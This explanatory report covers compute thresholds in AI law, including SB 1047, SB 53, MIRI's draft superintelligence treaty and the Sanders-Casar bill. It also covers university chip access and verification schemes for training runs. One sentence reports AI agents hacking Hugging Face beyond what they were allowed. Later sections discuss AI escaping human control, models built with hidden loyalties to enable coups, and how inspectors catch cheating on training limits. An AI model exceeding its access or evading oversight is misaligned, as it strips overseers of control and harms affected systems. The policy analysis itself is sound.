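### The fight over SB 1047

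The fiercest argument about thresholds and open models was over SB 1047, the California bill discussed earlier. Its final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It required developers to be able to shut a covered model down and to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers that failed to take such care.

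Open-weight developers worried most about what other people might do with their models. The bill made the original developer responsible for modified versions unless the person who modified the model used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. That much computing takes about 21 million H100 hours at 40% of top speed, so almost nobody who modified a model would have become responsible for it. If a university fine-tuned Llama below this threshold, Meta would have remained responsible for the university's changes, and the university would not have been liable.

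Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 would harm academics and open-source developers because companies would stop releasing models that they could be punished for. Eight California members of Congress also opposed the bill. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had by then limited the shutdown requirement to copies of a model under the developer's control. His supporters said the bill required only reasonable care, which a developer could show by testing how easily someone could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning before releasing the weights.

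No open-weight model known at the time would have reached the bill's compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was at about two-fifths of it, so claims that the bill would immediately have crippled academic research were wrong. But academics depend on companies to release large models that they can't train themselves. If Meta had decided that its next model was too risky to release in California, researchers would have lost access to it, even though their own training runs were far below the threshold.

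The threshold could also have changed. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a state agency would have been able to update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Supporters saw this as a way to keep up with the technology, but small developers saw no guarantee that the agency wouldn't lower the threshold.

In his veto message, Governor Newsom made almost the opposite complaint, that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. When OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That threshold depends on the type of harm, not on computing power. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should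 have signed the original bill. The same month, the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

### Does training compute track danger?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a line quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Cohere develops models and had a commercial interest in the rules, but her argument relies mostly on public facts.

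Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which a government institute in Abu Dhabi had released less than a year earlier. By the rule of thumb, the smaller model took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train and the larger one 3.8 × 10^24, more than five times as many. A threshold between those figures would have covered only the weaker model. Better data and training methods explain much of the smaller model's advantage.

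She also argued that developers can improve a model in ways that a count of training operations largely misses, such as letting it spend more time on each answer or giving it tools like a search engine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Distilling a stronger model can also give a developer comparable capabilities with much less compute.

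The problem of longer thinking has grown since Hooker wrote. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it if given enough computing at the time of use. This has limits because a model's performance tends to level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computing. A GPT-4-level model, for example, might not make good use of 100,000 times as much. A threshold that included computing at the time of use would depend on how each customer ran the model, which the developer of an open-weight model can't know.

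Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look from regulators, though they agree that thresholds are "not sufficient" by themselves. Tests of a model's abilities, its number of users and other evidence would then help determine what its developer must do.

Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. It is also cheap to calculate, and a cloud provider can roughly check it from billing records. Testing for dangerous abilities costs far more, and requiring such a test for every model would burden universities more than any threshold now in force.

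Hooker and her opponents disagree less than their argument suggests. She recommended thresholds that change with the technology and combine compute with other measures of risk, while Heim and Koessler want regulators to update thresholds and study alternatives such as "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. They differ mainly on how much damage a threshold does if it filters models badly. It can make the developer of a harmless model do unnecessary testing, or let a dangerous model through without a closer look.

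### Most new Claude models fall below 10^26

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is the best evidence yet that a compute threshold can miss leading models. In it, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. "In many cases they used considerably less," he wrote, adding that public estimates had typically been too high.

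*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that an Anthropic employee said the figure included the later stages of training, which California also counts. Vladimir Nesov pointed out there that the word "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under state law, but the reports the law requires for each frontier model wouldn't cover most of what it released this year. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. A less careful company with equally efficient methods would have no duty to do so in California, New York or Illinois.

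The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that the threshold in California's SB 53 would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. The Reason Foundation predicted in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that a fixed threshold would miss efficient new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them.

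The obvious remedy is to lower the compute threshold. A draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote would set it at 10^25 FLOPs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley's startups. He also argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

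Sacks compared the proposed line with about 10^27 operations for leading models, a figure that is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $21 million at $3 per chip-hour, so nearly every startup today would fall below the line. Sacks's claim that startups would "eventually" cross it is better supported. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Those forecasts depend partly on outside estimates of compute, so they may be too high if Kaplan is right, but the number of models above the line will almost certainly grow as computing gets cheaper.

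Anthropic can afford to comply more easily than smaller competitors, which gives it a commercial reason to favor broad rules. However, a threshold of 10^25 operations would probably also cover many Anthropic models that the state laws do not cover now.

If the Swiss universities behind Apertus trained a 120-billion-parameter successor on the same 15 trillion tokens, they would use 1.08 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. They would lose the open-source exemption in Europe and face the same systemic-risk duties as Google. A revenue test could protect them from similar duties in the United States, but it would also exempt any poorly funded group that released a dangerous model.

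Biden's order set a much lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, which came close to applying to academic work. A month after Trump revoked the order, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory that works with Stanford and other universities, released Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of thumb, training it took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the biological threshold.

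The order would have required little more than notifying the government and sharing safety test results. Officials had good reason to want to know about such projects, since researchers at Arc and Stanford later used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 illustrates why low thresholds are tempting and why they affect scientists first. Dangerous work in biology may need far less computing than a leading chatbot, and much of it happens at universities.

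No single threshold solves this problem. The states' threshold of 10^26 spares small developers but misses many of the best models. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover more of those models, but also the largest academic projects. Legislators can ease this tradeoff by setting a low threshold that at first triggers only a very light duty, such as a one-page notice, and imposing costly duties only after tests show that a model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar approach, but someone would have to pay for the tests.

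Kaplan was writing about another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on themselves. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, so it might track capability more closely than a count of operations. But it doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train the model to solve problems and write code, and outsiders can't estimate loss from a cloud bill.

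### Why universities are short of chips

For now, most university researchers have too few chips to come near any threshold. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three or less out of five, and only a tenth had access to chips as good as the H100. The sample is small, and researchers frustrated with their equipment may have been more willing to answer.

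An earlier survey gives less cause for concern. CSET questioned more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies for *The Main Resource is the Human*, and more of them saw a lack of skilled people as their main constraint than a lack of computing power. CSET published the survey in April 2023, though, when the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT had barely begun.

Better engineering can make up for some of the shortage. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, trained it on 64 chips for three days. The Brown group worked out how to do the same training on four chips in 18 days, using 72 chip-days instead of 192. A doctoral student can wait 18 days, but training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens with 16 H100s would take 32 years.

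The shortage of AI chips at American universities is almost entirely a matter of price, although critics sometimes cite it as a harm of compute governance. No export rule stops Stanford from buying H100s in California. But an eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and universities wait behind technology companies with far larger budgets. Export controls may even help American universities slightly by preventing some foreign buyers from competing for the same chips.

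The rules matter much more in China. A laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing couldn't lawfully import an H100 even if it had the money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. C4ADS found that some Chinese universities had bought restricted chips through resellers, which suggests that the controls made computing scarcer and more expensive for them but did not cut it off.

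Researchers in Brazil, Malaysia and the other three countries under BIS's November 2026 license requirement now face both problems, because the exclusion for American companies doesn't cover local public universities. A department in São Paulo that has raised the money for 16 H100s may therefore have to wait for BIS to approve the purchase, even though training a leading model on them would take more than a lifetime. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let the department buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. BIS could restore a similar exception at little risk.

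Solid measurements of how chip controls have affected research are scarce, partly because so much else changed at the same time. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating ties to China in 2018. Scientists with Chinese collaborators then did worse than those with collaborators in other countries, especially in the impact of their work. That decline began four years before the first AI chip controls of October 2022 and had nothing to do with computing, so comparing the number of joint American and Chinese papers before and after the controls would show very little about their effect.

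### A gaming card above the limit

Researchers with little money often use gaming cards, and export controls have reached those too. In October 2023 BIS changed how it measured restricted chips and set one limit at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about $1,600, performs about 660 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 5,280 (660 × 8), just over the limit.

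BIS had tried to avoid a repeat of the Power Mac episode by exempting most consumer chips and letting exporters send a few of the most powerful gaming chips to China after notifying the agency. Nvidia nonetheless stopped regular sales of the RTX 4090 there, and prices rose as buyers rushed to buy the remaining stock. In December, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with 11% fewer processing cores that fell just under the limit.

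Gamers lost little in practice. The control also did little for security, because a Chinese laboratory could use the slower card for most experiments, though it did make filling data centers with the faster RTX 4090 less attractive. Sastry and colleagues proposed exempting consumer hardware, but the RTX 4090 shows how hard this is when limits are based on speed, since a fast gaming card is also a cheap AI chip.

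### Public computers

Governments can address the price problem by buying computers for researchers to share. The largest public machines are now big enough to train serious models. The table shows how long some of them would take to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of top speed if one project used the whole machine.

| System | AI chips | Days to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 12 |
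| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,800 | 27 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | About 5,400 | 54 |
| Horizon, Texas (scheduled for 2026) | About 4,000, of a newer type | 32 |

Apertus is the best evidence that this can work. The Swiss universities trained it on as many as 4,096 of Alps' chips, using about 6 million chip-hours, and published the weights, the code and the means of reconstructing the training data. Few companies disclose that much, and outside researchers can use what was published to study how training data affects a model's behavior. But Alps also serves weather forecasters, physicists and many others, so only a few groups could ever get that large a share of it.

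The United States has relied more on sharing existing computing resources. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot matches researchers with time on government supercomputers and computing that companies donate. It has supported hundreds of projects, but on a much smaller budget than the $2.6 billion over six years that a federal task force recommended. In 2025 the NSF began looking for an organization to run a permanent version.

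California has made less progress. SB 1047 would have created a public cloud called CalCompute, but it was vetoed. SB 53 revived the idea, but AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* says the law only set up a consortium to develop a framework for creating the cloud. The law itself gives researchers no computing power. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, and even this planning depends on the legislature providing money.

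Public computing does much less to relieve shortages caused by rules. European machines mainly serve researchers in the countries that pay for them, and none of these programs will help a laboratory in Beijing. They also don't change the duties that apply above a compute threshold. A university that used JUPITER to train an open model with more than 10^25 operations would get the computing for free but would still have the full set of systemic-risk duties.

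Researchers who get their computing this way also come to depend on whoever provides it. When the NAIRR pilot began, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. A researcher who wants to publish an unflattering study of Microsoft's models might hesitate to rely on Microsoft's credits, and students who learn on Nvidia's software are likely to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

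Government support for research can also depend on politics. In April 2025 the NSF began canceling research grants that no longer fitted the administration's priorities, including studies of misinformation. In July it suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, during a dispute between the university and the administration, and in August a federal judge ordered it to restore them. These grants provided money rather than computing time, but the NSF also runs NAIRR. An official could stop a project on political misinformation just as effectively by declining to renew its computing time.

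Published criteria and reviewers from outside the government would make such a refusal easier to detect. The NSF could also guarantee a project's allocation until its end date unless the researchers break the rules, since losing access halfway through a training run can waste all the work already done. A second source of computing would help even more. A researcher who can apply to a state program or buy time on a commercial cloud doesn't have to give up a project because one agency dislikes it. This is a good reason for California to build CalCompute even if NAIRR grows.

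## Treaties that would cap training runs

The strictest proposals for compute governance would cap the computing anyone in the world may use to train a model, even on rented chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a particularly detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Their fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

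No country has adopted the draft, and the drafters admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls it an example of such an agreement, and the drafters describe their numbers as guesses. The draft is still useful for testing how much control governments would need to prevent every dangerous training run, rather than just make most of them harder.

### Who would have to register

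Under the draft, a "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, work on the same task or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit makes the rule stricter for some newer chips. An H200 computes no faster than an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s would be a covered cluster.

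Every covered cluster would have to be in a monitored facility that the government had declared to the coalition's technical body. Owners could keep their chips, but officials might move a small cluster into a larger data center, where the owner would use it remotely. Governments would register the chips by location, type and serial number, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips, even within a country, would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

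The draft gives governments 120 days to find and register all these clusters. But an appendix allows 100 days for clusters of more than 100 H100s and two years for the smallest, so the drafters don't seem to expect governments to meet the 120-day deadline.

BIS's rule on remote access starts at about 760 H100s. Heim guessed that a rule covering users of more than 1,000 chips would affect fewer than 100 organizations. A limit of 16 chips would affect many more startups and university departments, though very few individuals.

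### The limits on training

The table shows what the draft would allow. The costs assume the same 40% efficiency and $3 per chip-hour as the earlier university examples.

| Training run | Rule | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to $21,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | $21,000 to $2.1 million |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Above $2.1 million |
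| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned | Above $210,000 |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Those figures are correct for 8-bit numbers at 50% efficiency. With 16-bit numbers at 40% efficiency, the same chips would need 18 days and five years. Either way, the drafters are right that hobbyists are unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, but a university laboratory could easily do so. A laboratory that trained a model on 16 H100s for 30 days would avoid registration but need approval for its project.

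The outright ban in the draft covers training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The draft would have banned the Swiss universities' Apertus model, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. The technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and could let exempt projects exceed this limit.

Companies could keep running the models they already had. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. The limit on further training would stop their owners from improving them much, but a new competitor couldn't lawfully train anything on the same scale. The cap would therefore preserve the lead of companies such as OpenAI and Google over newcomers.

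### Two signatures for a training run

Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Before training started, Brazil would report the run to the technical body, which would get access to all the code and training data.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China would come to the facility and check that the code used only methods on an approved list.
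3. Both would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes.
4. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model, and could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The draft doesn't require an inspector to give reasons, and it gives the university no way to appeal. Brazil could complain on the university's behalf, but the Executive Council, which would settle the dispute, would at first consist of only the United States and China.

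Officials would also monitor how owners used every covered cluster. The permitted methods include resident inspectors, cameras and a switch that would let the council disable chips remotely, although engineers are working on less intrusive ways to verify compliance. If officials couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

The draft would allow "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites, an idea taken from the treaty that bans chemical weapons. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council could order an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. For undeclared sites in each other's territory, they would have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers.

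### Policing ideas as well as chips

A cap on computing loses its effect if researchers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, regulators would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Around six months later, a single RTX 4090 gaming card would reach the limit. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

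The treaties would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, faster AI chips and advances in making them. Once a treaty's technical body classified a line of research as prohibited, member countries would have to stop people from doing it and could not fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

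American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing people who had worked on restricted topics, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

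The closest American precedent is the "born secret" rule, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment somebody thinks of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this rule is constitutional. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

### Power at the top

The council could admit other countries, but until it did, the United States and China would run the agreement. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the entire text without any other member's consent. They would also appoint the technical body's director, who could change the training limits immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

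As a last resort, a member could use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes to stop the development of superintelligence in any country, including one that never joined. The draft presumes that unauthorized training that violates its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A country that trained another Apertus without permission could therefore be accused of trying to build a machine capable of destroying humanity. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and the council would review it, but the two countries most able to carry one out would be reviewing their own attacks.

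Withdrawing would do little to free a country from the treaty's limits. The country would have to give a year's notice, remove or disable its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and accept that other countries might still attack it if it pursued superintelligence.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would apply only to the United States. It would permanently outlaw systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence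 was fully staffed and had written rules.

The department would then enforce the ban and give charters to companies that wanted to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, listed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would work mainly through licensing and criminal law, whereas MIRI's draft relies heavily on locating and monitoring chips.

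Critics object that the bill would ban AI that people already use. It would prohibit developing, funding, deploying or possessing any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate such research and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

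When Casar and Sanders unveiled the bill, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which has a compute threshold, but the problem with the separate ban on precursor traits remains. Another listed trait is the ability to deceive humans, which, read literally, could cover an ordinary chatbot. A student who had downloaded an open-weight model might then possess a banned system. Courts or the new department might read the list more narrowly, but people shouldn't have to risk prison to learn how it applies to them. MIRI's draft is more lenient, since it would generally let people keep using existing models.

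The bill would also give the executive branch broad discretion. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could understaff the department, and one who disliked a company could delay its charter. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only AI that builds better AI.

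### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known general argument for accepting such control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black one would destroy the civilization that drew it unless that civilization had unusually strong protections. A way to make nuclear weapons from household materials would be a black ball, because a few people among billions would use it.

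Bostrom argued that today's world could not survive such a discovery because governments can't reliably stop small groups from acting, countries can't reliably cooperate and some people want to do harm. Civilization might then need extremely effective policing and global governance. His most extreme example was a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear, to detect people preparing an attack. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, and recognized that such powers could lead to tyranny.

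Scher and colleagues at MIRI believe that even a well-meaning company could lose control of a superintelligent system, because developers don't know how to make one share human goals. They argue that the limits have to be global, since a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also want governments to act before anyone can build a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

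The argument's first premise is that superintelligence is likely and dangerous enough to justify such a treaty. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, which means most gave a lower figure. Even a 1% chance of extinction would justify large sacrifices, but the lower the risk, the more it matters whether the treaty creates dangers of its own.

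If the risk is 10% and the agreement would halve it, the benefit would be enormous. But a 5% chance that the agreement led to permanent global tyranny would cancel that benefit for anyone who considers the two outcomes equally bad. Nobody can estimate either number well. Bostrom's argument is a strong reason for control, but it doesn't show that the reasons against control are weaker.

Another premise is that society couldn't adapt in time. To people who prefer better defenses, the drafters reply that attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, such as biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could do great damage first. This is plausible for particular weapons but harder to assess for the unknown technologies that the drafters also expect superintelligence to invent.

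The control would also have to work without monitoring everyone. Training a leading model now takes thousands of specialized chips, so officials can monitor data centers instead of people. If the research restrictions failed, better methods would reduce the number of chips needed, making AI more like the bomb in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment that people could build at home. Governments would then have to choose between monitoring home computers and abandoning the control.

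Delay may already have made the draft out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was enough to control training, because existing models couldn't obviously do much to help create superintelligence. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would be more invasive. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Under an agreement that started now, governments might therefore have to monitor what people ask existing models to do.

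### The case that control makes society fragile

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call it "nonproliferation", a term that covers policies limiting how many people can get powerful AI, including export controls, licensing and bans on open-weight models. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take time to change how they work. That would give society time to build defenses.

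They doubt that nonproliferation can be enforced for long. Knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, so governments would need ever stronger measures and unprecedented cooperation. Scher and colleagues agree that the cost is falling, but conclude that governments must therefore restrict the research too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the attempt would do harm even if it partly succeeded. Limiting access would leave a few companies or governments in control of the technology and reduce competition and accountability. If most of society relied on a handful of models, a single flaw or successful attack could affect everyone. Fewer independent researchers could look for weaknesses, and fewer defenders could build their own tools. If a dangerous model escaped the controls anyway, society would have little practice in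 coping with it.

Some critics of these treaties would instead strengthen defenses where attacks happen. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, and a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. These defenses still work when someone obtains a forbidden model, and they don't require anyone to inspect a university's training data.

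This is a strong argument about ordinary misuse, and it applies especially to the rule that would let American and Chinese inspectors veto everyone else's research. It is weaker for an AI system that can evade human control, because filters and patches might not stop such a system. MIRI's draft would also let defenders keep using existing models, including open-weight ones. The main disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems much more dangerous than those models are coming soon.

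Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, partly because AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They still expect human institutions to set the pace of AI's effects, and consider societal resilience the most neglected defense.

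### When one project has the best AI

Other researchers worry more about who will control the technology. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove an old protection against dictators. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, police and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did that work, a very small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

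AI could help one person or a small group seize power in at least three ways. A head of state could replace human staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. Concentrating advanced development in a single project makes exclusive access more likely and leaves no rival with comparable systems to detect or resist a takeover.

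Scher and colleagues say that a globally monitored AI development project may be one condition for eventually lifting the restrictions in MIRI's draft, though the draft wouldn't set one up at the start. If everyone else had stopped developing AI, the project's leaders could gain the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The draft's exemptions are a more immediate concern. The technical body could permit larger training runs for activities it considered safe, and military data centers could receive less intrusive inspections. If Washington and Beijing both wanted exemptions for their own laboratories, no other member could stop them.

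The same work also supports oversight. An uninspected AI company could build secret loyalties into its models or keep its best model for its own leaders. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what the most advanced systems can do, and AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend sharing access to AI systems among different parts of government and having armed forces buy from several suppliers. To follow this advice, a government would need to know who was training the most powerful models, and records of large computing clusters could help it find out.

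People who fear abuse of compute controls have a reason to support some inspection of the largest developers. But audits by several independent bodies spread power instead of concentrating it in a council of two governments that can veto everyone's training runs and disable their chips.

### The drafters' replies and safeguards

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralized AI chips, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument would be persuasive if the company could keep the superintelligence under control, and the fears about coups support it. But they compare their agreement only with an uncontrolled race. Audits and published safety tests would be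 a third option, though they would consider it too weak to prevent extinction.

They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research. That makes the proposal look more practical, but doesn't show that adding to those powers would be safe. For privacy, they say in a footnote that checks would need to be secure and "narrowly scoped when possible." The articles themselves contain more specific protections:

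| Concern | Protection in the text | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supervised and logged access; inspectors can't take data or storage devices away | The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives |
| Researchers | Their home country may supervise interviews; reports should keep sensitive details confidential | No right to refuse an interview, and no independent appeal against a research ban |
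| People who report violations | Ban on retaliation, secure channels and asylum | Protection depends partly on the government they have accused |
| Military action | Last resort, public explanation and no annexation | Council members review their own actions |

The rule on sharing information undermines the first protection. The draft's commentary says that training data can include medical records, bank details and trade secrets. An inspector couldn't carry a hospital's files out of the building, but if the technical body wrote a report describing them, it would have to send both governments an unfiltered copy.

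Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could add protections such as transparency and narrow legal powers when they put the agreement into domestic law, but the draft doesn't require this. A researcher whose work the technical body had prohibited could ask it to change what it prohibits. If it refused, a researcher in a country without independent courts might have no outside body to appeal to.

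## Checking how chips are used without reading the work

MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors all the code and training data behind every large run they approved. Engineers are working on checks that would reveal far less. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the problem these checks are meant to solve. A developer has to convince an inspector that no training run on its chips went over an agreed limit, while keeping its training data, code and model weights secret. The inspector assumes that the developer would cheat if it could avoid detection.

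Cryptography offers a way to check how chips are used without reading the work, as an article in Lawfare explains. The developer runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the inspector only the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data.

Such evidence covers only the work that the developer has declared, so even a perfect proof about one training run can't rule out undeclared work on other chips. The inspector therefore also needs a reliable list of the developer's chips, which is one reason people who want these checks also want chip records and location verification.

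### Saved snapshots and spot re-computation

Shavit's design relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who has the file can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash or, in practice, find a different file that matches. The design works like this:

1. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the work, copies those weights to the developer's own storage and records their hash.
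2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run. This contains the settings, the training data in order and full copies of the model from regular points along the way, called checkpoints. The inspector gets only hashes of the transcript.
3. The inspector picks some chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. The developer loads the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes.
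5. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, uses the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two only have to match approximately, because tiny hardware differences add up.
6. The cluster checks the transcript against the limit and reports whether the run passed.

The developer would pay for the pauses, for storing the checkpoints and for repeating some of the work. Shavit didn't measure the total cost, but expected it to grow in proportion to the computing used. He noted that developers would accept a 1% increase in costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

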